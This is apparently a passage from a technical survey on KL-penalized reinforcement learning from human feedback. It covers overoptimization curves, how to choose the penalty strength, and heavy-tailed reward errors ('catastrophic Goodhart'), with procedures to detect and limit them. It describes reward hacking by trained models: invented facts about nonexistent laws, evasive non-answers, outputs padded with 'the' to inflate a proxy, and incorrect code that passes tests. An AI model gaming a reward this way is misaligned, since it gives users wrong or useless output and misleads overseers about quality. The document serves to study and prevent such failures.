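For a true reward between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is at most $t^2/8$ whatever the distribution, and the same steps give a limit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Replacing $R$ with $1-R$ shows that the true reward can't fall by more than this either:

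$$\big|J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_0)\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

This guarantee holds even if the proxy is wrong, because the proxy doesn't appear in it. At 0.02 nats, the true reward can fall by at most 0.1. But the protection ends at 2 nats, where the limit reaches 1, and tighter limits give up much of the possible improvement. Limiting the fall to 0.05 requires keeping the KL to 0.005 nats, which on the 1% problem lets success rise only to about 2.1%. The limit also applies only to the true reward. If the proxy is heavy-tailed, the average of $e^{tR}$ for that proxy is infinite, and its gain can be huge at a tiny KL.

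The formula needs the KL of whole responses, but the KL in a training log may be a different quantity. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning gained proxy reward between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL was 0.001 nats at step 15 and 0.007 at step 45. If those were the KLs of whole responses on such questions, the two checkpoints' accuracies could differ by at most 8 points. Chance may explain part of the fall on so few questions, but more likely the log averaged the KL over tokens, and the KL of whole responses was hundreds of times larger. By the end of training, accuracy had dropped by 43 points on a larger set of 320 questions.

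### When the error is Gaussian, and when labels run out

Suppose the proxy is $R+X$, where the error $X$ is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The proxy's standard deviation is then $\sigma/r$, so the best policy for it gains $(\sigma/r)\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ in proxy reward. Among responses with a given proxy score, each extra point of proxy is worth only $r^2$ points of true reward on average. The true gain is therefore

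$$r^2\cdot\frac{\sigma}{r}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}=r\,\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With $r=0.8$ and a KL of 2 nats, the proxy reward rises by 2.5 standard deviations of the true reward, while the true reward rises by 1.6. With a perfect proxy, the true reward would have risen by 2. This kind of error reduces the improvement but never makes further optimization harmful, because the true reward keeps rising with the KL, so a designer who knew that all errors were like this would have no reason to stop early.

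The amount of preference data imposes another limit. Aouad and colleagues point out that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and in their model the data reveal nothing about any others. If a fraction $q$ of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the best a policy can do is roughly to pick the best of $2qM$ random draws. That limits the gain to

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \ln(1+2qM)\}},$$

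so a KL budget much above $\ln(1+2qM)$ can't add true reward. If $qM$ is 1,000, this is 7.6 nats. Doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7 nats to the useful budget and about 4% to the possible gain.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its choices. As the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest true gain rose almost exactly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, though for the smallest proxy $\ln M$ fitted about as well. They selected or reweighted baseline responses without training a policy. Nobody can measure $q$ directly, so the formula is more useful for deciding how much to raise a budget after collecting more data than for setting the first one.

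### The overoptimization curves

In real training, the true reward often falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward and called it the *gold* reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

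With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and coefficients $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method and proxy, the gold reward followed

$$\text{best-of-}n:\ \ d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\ \ d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks, and the other columns follow from the same formulas.

| Method | Peak at $d$ | Gain at the peak | KL at which the gain is gone | Share of the peak gain at a quarter of its KL |
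|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $a/(2b)$ | $a^2/(4b)$ | 4 times the peak's | 75% |
| Reinforcement learning | $e^{a/b-1}$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ | 7.4 times the peak's | 85% |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and confirmed it up to $n=60{,}000$, where the KL is about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the baseline, because its slope there is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, which moves the peak to a larger KL. More preference data also gave better results, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at nearly the same KL.

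Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so a KL budget that is safe for one method is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other.

The most important finding for choosing β is that, in runs with different KL penalties, the gold reward at a given KL was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the run settle sooner, much like early stopping, and its only other effect was to raise the proxy reward at a given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings. If the finding holds, β sets where a run ends on the curve of gold reward against KL, and a designer who monitors the true reward can get the same outcome by stopping when it peaks.

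*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold reward. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Not every imperfect proxy makes the gold reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a proxy that is wrong by a constant. This proxy still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n can use it without harm no matter how many samples it draws.

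### Newer models and newer defenses

With newer models, the gold reward sometimes levels off instead of falling. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters at β = 0.005. They used two larger reward models as the gold standard and judges from an unrelated model family to check those reward models. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the proxy gain had no matching gain in the gold reward. The gold reward never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak.

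Wang and colleagues attribute this plateau to the KL penalty. They compare it with single runs at other settings, where the fall was 0.067 at β = 0.001 and at most 0.007 at β = 0.01 and β = 0.05. The comparison is suggestive, but a fall of 0.067 is within the range they saw at β = 0.005, so it could be ordinary variation between runs.

Large changes in behavior also did not show up in the plateau. Models trained against one proxy invented details about nonexistent laws, novels or towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Models trained against the other proxy explained how to look up the answers to factual questions instead of answering them. In the most extreme case, the share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. Choosing β only by average gold reward could have led to any of these models.

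The old curve still appears in other settings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with rubrics, which are checklists of what a good response should contain, and tested them on different benchmarks from the same fields. On the medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy climbed to 72%. On the science benchmark, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

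A good defense would raise the curve itself, so that the model gains more true reward at the same KL. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose one called SignCert-PO. GRPO raises the probability of responses that score above the average of their group and lowers the rest. SignCert-PO calculates how much the last layer of the reward model would have to change before a given response switched from one side of the average to the other:

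$$\Delta=\frac{|\text{score}-\text{group average}|}{\|\text{features}-\text{average features}\|}.$$

The features are the numbers that the last layer turns into a score. SignCert-PO multiplies each response's contribution by $1-\epsilon/\Delta$, so a response that would switch easily has little influence or a reversed one.

The table gives win rates against human-written responses, as judged by the gold model, for three of the six combinations tested. The ordinary method is a variant of GRPO.

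| Task and model | Baseline | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO | Best rival defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 38.3% |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in every combination except the second row's. In the third row, ordinary training ended below the baseline despite a KL penalty. For summaries with Pythia 1B, the ordinary run's gold reward peaked at about 100 nats, and even stopping there would have given a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO reached at the end of training. SignCert-PO still needs the penalty, though. At β = 0.001 the gold reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, while at 0.005 and 0.01 SignCert-PO did better than ordinary training. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings using the same gold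 win rate they reported, which isn't possible without a gold model.

### Weakening the penalty in reasoning training

When a program checks the answers, the reward has fewer errors to exploit, so the case for a strong penalty is weaker. Dymetman cites two 2025 papers that advocate dropping the penalty entirely as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. The pass/fail formula partly supports them, because a moderate β suppresses progress on hard problems. But it doesn't support reducing β to zero, since at β = 0.05 the penalized optimum already succeeds more than 99.99% of the time on a problem with a baseline success rate of 0.01%.

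Even a very small penalty favors a policy that keeps the baseline's variety of correct answers. It also discourages changes that don't increase the reward. At β = 0.01, a run that drifts 100 nats from its baseline has one point subtracted from its reward. If β is zero, the objective doesn't include the baseline, and training can erase abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

Researchers have often found that models trained on checked answers lose variety. Accuracy on a single attempt rises, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds falls, sometimes below the baseline's. Suppose a baseline has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and training produces a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Accuracy on one attempt rises from 5% to 50%, while the chance of success within 100 attempts falls from 99.4% to 50%.

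A small β doesn't reliably prevent this, because a network may be unable to represent the ideal policy. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols, where a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. The model's choice of last symbol depends only on the middle one, so it can't check for a match. The easiest way to be correct is to repeat one symbol. At β = 0.2 the trained model produced one of three such sequences 97% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it produced a single one 97% of the time. The baseline restricted to correct answers would have spread about half its probability over the other six correct sequences. As β shrinks, the reward difference counts for more, so a narrow model that is nearly always right scores better than a varied one that is right less often.

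Experiments that vary only the penalty mostly favor keeping some of it when the reward is fragile. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty rather than for correct code, and compared penalty strengths of β = 0 and β = 0.005. The penalty moderately reduced the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), models trained on questions without checkable answers tended to shorten their written reasoning until little was left, and a larger KL coefficient helped preserve it. Neither result shows that a penalty is necessary when a reliable program checks the answers.

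### Resetting the reference

A compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current model. If every round reaches its optimum, this is equivalent to lowering β. On the problem with 1% baseline success, successive rounds at β = 0.5 raise the success rate to 7%, 36%, 80%, 97% and 99.6%. Resetting the reference therefore recovers improvement that a fixed reference would prevent.

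They also make the logged KL misleading. In this example, the KL from the current reference never exceeds 0.42 nats, while the final policy is 4.56 nats from the original baseline. Zhang moves the reference even more often, by measuring the penalty from whichever recent checkpoint generated the data. This avoids storing a separate reference model, but nothing in the objective limits the total distance from the original baseline.

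If the proxy is wrong, resets let the model exploit the proxy's errors further. Collecting new labels between rounds can help, because a new reward model can correct the errors exploited in the last round. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $b\,d\ln k$ to the gold reward. At the distance where a single round peaks, two rounds would give 69% more gold reward than one. They didn't test this, and the estimate depends on $a$ and $b$ staying the same from round to round.

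### A procedure for choosing β

The right β has to be found by experiment, because it depends on errors in the reward that nobody has measured.

1. Pick a judge that plays no part in training, preferably from a different model family than the reward model. Wang and colleagues found that reward models score responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high. Where the outcome can be checked directly, check it. Add a few tests for specific failures, such as invented facts or refusals to answer.
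2. Sample about 1,000 baseline responses for each of a set of prompts, and score them with both the proxy and the judge. Weighting them by $e^{\text{proxy}/\beta}$ predicts the KL and the true gain for every β, which rules out values that are clearly too large or too small.
3. Train with several of the remaining values, each about a third of the one before, and change nothing else. The studies above used values from 0.001 to 0.05, but the right range depends on the scale of the reward.
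4. Score checkpoints from every run with the judge, and plot the smoothed score against the KL from the original baseline. If the curves coincide, as they did for Gao and colleagues, β hardly matters and the stopping point does. If one curve is higher, use that β.
5. Stop at the peak, or before it. Both of Gao's formulas are flat near the top, so a checkpoint at a quarter of the peak's KL keeps most of the gain and leaves less room for harm that the judge misses.
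6. Test the chosen checkpoint once, on new prompts, against the baseline.

The last step is necessary because the highest score among many checkpoints is partly due to luck. A win rate measured on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If 40 checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be almost 5 points too high on average. Checkpoints scored on the same prompts share much of their error, which makes the bias smaller but doesn't remove it.

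The proxy's own score cannot replace the judge's at any of these steps. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three reward models each picked the best of up to 405 responses. The ordinary reward model scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model rated the ordinary model's picks the lowest.

Researchers should report the judge's score together with the whole-response KL from the original baseline, even if they have reset the reference, because readers can learn little from β alone.

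## Checking whether heavy-tailed reward errors defeat the KL penalty

A small KL divergence from the baseline limits how much reward a policy can gain if the baseline's rewards are normally distributed, but not if they are heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the baseline, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, those policies have about the same true reward as the baseline, so optimization achieves almost nothing. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

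A reward is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding $t$, written $\bar F(t)$, eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) illustrates the difference with 10,000 draws from a normal distribution and 10,000 from a heavy-tailed one. The normal draws span less than 10, while the heavy-tailed draws include values around 400.

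### A high average from very rare responses

Suppose the proxy reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ for $t \ge 1$. This is a Pareto distribution with mean 1.5, and rewards above any threshold $t$ average $1.5t$. A new policy can behave like the baseline except that it produces rewards above some threshold more often.

| Threshold | Baseline's chance of exceeding it | New policy's chance | Average proxy reward | KL (nats) |
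|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | $10^{-27}$ | 0.001% | 15,000 | 0.0005 |

The second policy makes some responses ten trillion times more likely. But KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over all the policy's responses. The logarithm is only about 30 for these responses, and they make up one in 100,000.

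For the general proof, Kwa and colleagues raise the chance of exceeding $t$ to $c/t$, which increases the average reward by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is then at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. With an exponential tail of scale $b$, where $\bar F(t)=e^{-t/b}$, the expression equals $c/b$ at every threshold, so each point of average reward takes $1/b$ nats. With a normal tail, the KL grows with $t$, so raising the average through extreme rewards requires the most KL.

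The true reward hardly changes under the table's second policy, which changes one response in 100,000. If the true reward is between 0 and 1, its average can't change by more than 0.00001. If it is unbounded but normally distributed, its average can rise by at most 0.024 standard deviations at that KL. For any other light-tailed true reward, the largest possible gain also shrinks to zero as the KL does. These limits hold even if the error depends on the true reward.

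### From rewards to text

A language model chooses tokens rather than rewards, so we still need to show that it can produce such a distribution of rewards. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each response by one factor if its proxy reward is above $t$ and by another factor if it is not. The ratio of new to old probability then depends only on the reward, so the KL between the two distributions of responses equals the KL between the two distributions of rewards. A token-by-token policy can reproduce the new distribution of responses by giving each next token the probability it has among the reweighted responses that begin with the same text.

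This step works because the model's own choices fully determine the text and the reward depends only on the finished response. In insulin dosing, by contrast, if an extraordinary reward depends on luck, such as how quickly the patient absorbs a meal, the policy can't make that luck more common by choosing doses.

Reading samples of the model's output might not expose the problem. A sample of 1,000 responses from the second policy in the table has only a 1% chance of including an extreme one, though a sample of that size from the first policy would almost certainly include some.

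### Each kind of tail and the penalty strength

The exact solution to the penalized objective divides by $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{(R+X)/\beta}]$. If $Z$ is infinite, no policy maximizes the objective. $Z$ is the product of $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{R/\beta}]$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{X/\beta}]$ when the error $X$ is independent of the true reward $R$. The table gives the error's factor, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{X/\beta}]$.

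| Error | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1.13 | 1.65 | 7.4 |
| Exponential, scale 1 | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |
| Pareto, $\bar F(t)=1/t^3$ | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The factor is finite at every β for normal errors, but for exponential errors it is finite only when β is larger than the scale of the errors. For heavy-tailed errors it is not finite at any β, so no penalty strength is enough.

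Where both factors are finite, independence has a pleasant consequence. The error's factor is the same for every level of true reward, so it cancels, and the optimal policy's probability of a true reward $r$ is proportional to

$$\pi_0(R=r)\,e^{r/\beta}.$$

With these errors, training gives the same true gain as training on the true reward at the same β, but it moves the policy farther from the baseline. For example, if the true reward and the error are independent and normal with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the true gain at β = 1 is one point with or without the error, but the error raises the KL from 0.5 to 2.5 nats.

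Kwa and colleagues state a broader theorem. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. Their printed proof assumes the limit it is supposed to establish. The cancellation above gives a valid proof when both factors are finite for every β, as they are with normal distributions. But their definition of light-tailed includes exponential errors. The theorem fails for these because no optimal policy exists when β is at or below the scale of the errors. With a scale of 1 and β = 0.5, each extra point of proxy reward from the extreme tail adds one nat of KL divergence, which adds only half a point of penalty. A policy can then improve the objective indefinitely by favoring ever larger errors. So lowering β can remove the penalty's protection even when the errors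 are light-tailed by the paper's definition.

### Selecting outputs above a threshold

Kwa and colleagues also consider optimizing without a KL penalty, by drawing outputs from the baseline until one has a proxy reward above a threshold. They assume that the error is independent of the true reward, has a tail heavier than the true reward's by more than a factor of $t$, and is *subexponential*. This last condition is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, and means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, it is almost always because one of the draws is very large. Under these assumptions, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to the baseline's average as the threshold rises.

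*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 essay that led to the paper, explains why by considering how high totals usually arise. Suppose the true reward and the error are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the total is 10. A split of 5 and 5 is then about 70 billion times as likely as a split of 10 and 0, so selecting for the total also selects for true reward. Two Pareto variables of the kind above can total over 100 because a given one exceeds 100, which has probability $10^{-6}$, or because both exceed 50, which has probability $6\times10^{-11}$. Nearly all high totals therefore come from one extreme part. If the error has the heavier tail, that part is the error, and the true reward is what it would have been without selection. If the true reward has the much heavier tail, selecting for the total favors high true reward.

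*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives the full proof, which divides the possible true rewards into four ranges. Very low and very high true rewards are too rare to affect the average. Moderately high ones would require a moderately large error, and the two together are also too rare. In the middle range, the tail of the error is so flat that selection hardly changes the relative frequency of different true rewards. *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) independently reached a similar conclusion by studying the correlation between a goal and its measure.

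By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error's tails fall faster than any exponential, the true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. Their proof assumes that the true reward is independent of the error and has no upper bound.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n with a bounded true reward and independent errors. As n grows, the average true reward approaches its maximum with normal errors, returns to the baseline's average with heavy-tailed errors, and levels off in between with exponential tails. That intermediate level equals the true reward of the KL-penalized policy whose β is the scale of the errors. For example, if the baseline answers correctly 10% of the time and the errors have a scale of 0.5, best-of-n levels off at 45% correct.

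Kwa and colleagues checked this by simulating best-of-n with n up to 65,536. They set the true reward's standard deviation to twice the error's whenever the error's was finite. With normal errors, the true reward kept rising. With lognormal or moderately heavy power-law errors, it peaked at an n between about 100 and 1,000 in five of six cases, and at a much larger n in the sixth. With an error so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, the true reward never rose noticeably. An n of 100 to 1,000 corresponds to a KL of 3.6 to 5.9 nats, so best-of-n reaches the bad outcome much farther from the baseline than the policies in the first table do.

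### Errors that depend on quality

The favorable result for light-tailed errors assumes that the error is independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues give an example to show how easily the result can fail without that assumption. The true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. They report that selecting for ever higher proxy rewards brings the average true reward back to its baseline of zero, but the limit is actually 1. Almost all very high proxy rewards come from outputs with true rewards between −1 and 1, and within that range a higher true reward makes a very high proxy reward more likely, so the true rewards of the selected outputs concentrate near 1.

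A small change to the noisy range restores their point. If the range is −1 to 0, the limit is 0 and all the gain disappears. If it is −2 to −1, the selected outputs end up one standard deviation below the baseline's average. Gui and colleagues prove the general version for bounded true rewards. With normal errors, the highest scores come from whichever level of true reward has the largest error variance. In one of their simulations where best-of-n eventually made outputs worse, the proxy still ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a worse example, in which the proxy is correct on average but its errors grow so quickly as outputs get worse that the true reward falls without limit.

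Real reward models show some of this dependence. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a larger variance. Suppose, for example, that half the baseline's responses are correct and that scores are normally distributed within each group, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct responses, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for incorrect ones.

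| Responses selected | Share correct |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Score above 2 | 64% |
| Score above 4 | 26% |
| Score above 6 | 1% |

This produces the rise and fall in true reward seen in overoptimization, without any heavy tail. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so they think dependence probably explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. They also allow that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' study may have been heavy-tailed.

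It is less clear how often heavy-tailed reward errors matter. Gui and colleagues analyzed published responses to problems in several fields and found few cases where the highest scores led best-of-n to choose poorly, all of them in code generation. That data had only 32 responses per prompt, which limits the KL to 2.5 nats.

### What the measurements found

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of at most 133 tokens generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

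They checked for heavy tails with Q–Q plots and the Hill estimator. A *Q–Q plot* compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a normal or exponential distribution, and a heavy upper tail bends away from the straight line toward higher scores. The *Hill estimator* divides each score above a cutoff by the cutoff and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power law $1/t^a$, this average settles near $1/a$ as the cutoff rises.

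On random tokens, the Pythia scores looked approximately normal. The Starling scores had heavier tails than a normal distribution and one outlier. Their Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 for part of the range but fluctuated elsewhere, so the result was ambiguous. On Llama's text, the Starling scores were roughly normal with a longer tail on the low side, and the Hill estimate did not stabilize. The result on Llama's text matters more because no one would use random tokens as a baseline.

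The Hill estimator by itself is weak evidence of heavy tails. It is always positive, even for normal data, and adding a constant to every reward changes it, even though a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. A sample of 16,000 responses can also miss rare ones. If the baseline produces a kind of response once in 20,000 tries, there is a 45% chance that the sample contains none, yet a policy could produce it 1% of the time with a KL divergence from the baseline of only 0.04 nats.

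To look beyond random samples, Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences with high rewards, using an optimization method designed to find inputs that break a model's safety training. The best sequence had a reward of 2.24, and Llama's log-probability of writing it was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the baseline and would gain about 0.026 points of reward. (The paper gives 0.019 because it drops the minus sign from the baseline's average reward of −0.33.) Selecting the best of the baseline's responses would gain far more reward at the same KL divergence.

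Producing such a sequence is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the penalty, which requires β to be below 0.026/13.35, or about 0.002. Some of the training runs in the previous section used a β of 0.001, so the margin of safety is smaller than one might expect from the huge KL. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

Later work on other reward models mostly agrees that rewards on ordinary text have light upper tails. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the top 20% of scores from a Skywork reward model followed a normal curve in all nine examples, though the rest of each distribution did not. In *BEACON* (2025), scores from a Nemotron model were roughly normal, with occasional low outliers, which don't help a policy raise its reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds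 for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), by Zhang, Li and colleagues, describes open reward models as often light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and the team had to amplify the tails artificially to study the failure. But they also trained a policy to attack a reward model with nonsensical token sequences, and under a KL penalty its rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. A reward model can therefore look safe on the baseline's usual text and have much larger errors elsewhere.

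### Would training find such a policy?

A language model's reward can't strictly be heavy-tailed. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, the model has finitely many possible responses, so one of them has the highest reward and the penalized objective always has an optimum. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well up to its maximum. This is reasonable, but the maximum changes the optimal policy. Suppose the Pareto reward stops at 1,000 and β is 1. Producing rewards near the maximum almost every time gains nearly 1,000 points and adds a penalty of only about 21. The optimal policy would therefore give extreme responses constantly, which anyone who looked at its output would notice.

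Kwa and colleagues agree that with a fixed β, both the reward and the KL would probably grow, and that near-baseline policies are only one family of policies with high objectives. They worry more about a cap on the KL, or a β that adjusts to keep the KL near a target. Suppose the model can change the quality of its responses, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the proxy reward is large, more extreme exploits raise it far more than better quality does. The model would then score best by giving up quality and using its limited KL for exploits. They present this informal argument as likely rather than proved.

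Training also has to sample extreme responses before it can make them more common. In a million responses from the Pareto baseline, the highest reward is typically around 100. To reach an average reward of 16 using responses with rewards above 100, the policy must produce them 10% of the time, which requires a KL divergence of about 1.1 nats. The policy in the first table with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats depends on responses the baseline produces once in $10^{18}$ tries, and no training run will sample one by chance.

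Gradual training can still reach extremes that the baseline almost never produces, if smaller errors of the same kind are rewarded along the way. Kwa and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model with one billion parameters. They used a reward model as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Each additional "the" raised the reward, so training could increase its use gradually. Although β adjusted to keep the KL near a target of 0.5, the proxy reward passed a billion and the model's responses filled up with "the". The experiment shows that a KL penalty can fail to contain such an error, but the trained policy did not look like the baseline. Plotting the highest reward in each batch would also make rewards of that size obvious.

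A pass/fail reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. Because the proxy then lies between 0 and 1, its expected value too can rise by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is only 0.012 at 0.0003 nats. Reward hacking is still possible at a larger KL. Suppose that on a hard programming problem the baseline writes a correct solution once in 10,000 tries and incorrect code that passes the tests once in 100. Both get the same reward, so the penalized optimum raises their probabilities by the same factor, and 99% of the passing answers are incorrect at every β.

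### How to check a reward for heavy tails

No sample can prove that a tail is light, because the distribution may be different beyond the largest value in the sample. A heavy tail can also go unnoticed for a long time. In one simulation by Gui and colleagues, the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, but the true reward was still rising at best-of-512. The following checks can still find a serious problem before training or early in it.

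1. Use the reward exactly as training will use it, including any rescaling. Compare responses to the same prompt, because pooling prompts with different spreads can make light tails look heavy.
2. Isolate the error where possible. Among responses known to be wrong, the true reward is constant, so the differences in score are differences in error. Plot the logarithm of the share of these scores above $t$ against $t$. A curve that gets steeper suggests normal errors, a straight line suggests exponential ones, and a curve that flattens suggests a heavy tail. If the line is straight, keep β well above the scale it implies.
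3. Estimate the shape of the tail only with enough data. The usual method fits a *generalized Pareto distribution* to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. Its shape parameter is positive for power laws (1/3 for the Pareto reward above) and negative if the scores have a hard upper limit. A shape near zero fits normal and exponential tails, but also lognormal ones, which are heavy.
4. Repeat the estimate at nearby thresholds, and distrust it if it changes much.
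5. Search for high-reward responses directly, including nonsensical ones. For each, divide the extra reward by the negative of its log-probability under the baseline. If the result is larger than β, the penalty is too weak to discourage that response.
6. Check the true quality of the top 1% of scores. When Gui and colleagues let one reward model score mathematics answers without seeing the questions, its top 1% were correct 3 percentage points less often than the average response. Best-of-n was most accurate at n = 4 and lost 6 points by n = 256.
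7. During training, log the highest reward in each batch and the share of the average that comes from the top 1% of responses. For the first policy in the Pareto example, that share is about 91%.

The warnings about the third and fourth checks come from *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026), which compared the toxicity scores of a language model with those of a slightly perturbed copy. With 2,000 prompts and 100 scores above the threshold, the fitted shape parameters differed by 0.28, and a standard test of the fit showed no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 requires at least 1,570 scores above the threshold for each model, or about 31,000 prompts if the threshold is the 95th percentile.

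Zhou also found that a bounded score can give nonsensical shapes. The toxicity scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, but the fits at the 95th percentile gave shapes of about 0.9 to 1.2, as if the tails were extremely heavy. After a transformation that removes the limits, the shapes at the 99th percentile were between −0.18 and 0, and the fits passed the test. For KL-penalized training, however, the relevant tails are those of the score in the form the training uses. A reward that is a probability can't cause catastrophic Goodhart, however heavy the tails of its transformed values are.

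### What clipping the reward costs

The simplest remedy for a heavy tail is to cap each response's reward. If training replaces every proxy reward above 100 with 100, the first policy in the Pareto example gains about 1 point instead of 15, and the second gains 0.001. In general, when all rewards lie in a range of width $M$, no policy can gain more than $M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the average reward instead makes matters worse. Once the average is close to the cap, the policy can improve the objective only by reducing the KL, and rare responses with extreme rewards keep the average high at the lowest KL.

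Clipping is harmless when the extreme values are errors, but the true reward can also be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, for which the largest profits and losses often matter most. Suppose a strategy earns 1 a day for 999 days and loses 2,000 on the next. It loses about 1 per day on average, but if training clips rewards to between −10 and 10, it appears to earn 0.99 per day. The clipped reward is itself a proxy, and its error is largest on the day of the large loss. Clipping only high rewards avoids this problem and still limits how much a policy can gain from errors that overrate a response.

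The designer also has to choose the cap. All responses that score above it earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the better ones. A cap at the baseline's 99th percentile would stop most exploits, but on a problem that the baseline solves once in 1,000 tries, it could also remove the difference in reward between a correct answer and a plausible but wrong one. A higher cap preserves that difference but lets larger reward errors through. If people judge the best-scoring baseline responses to be truly better than the ones just below, the cap should be above their scores.

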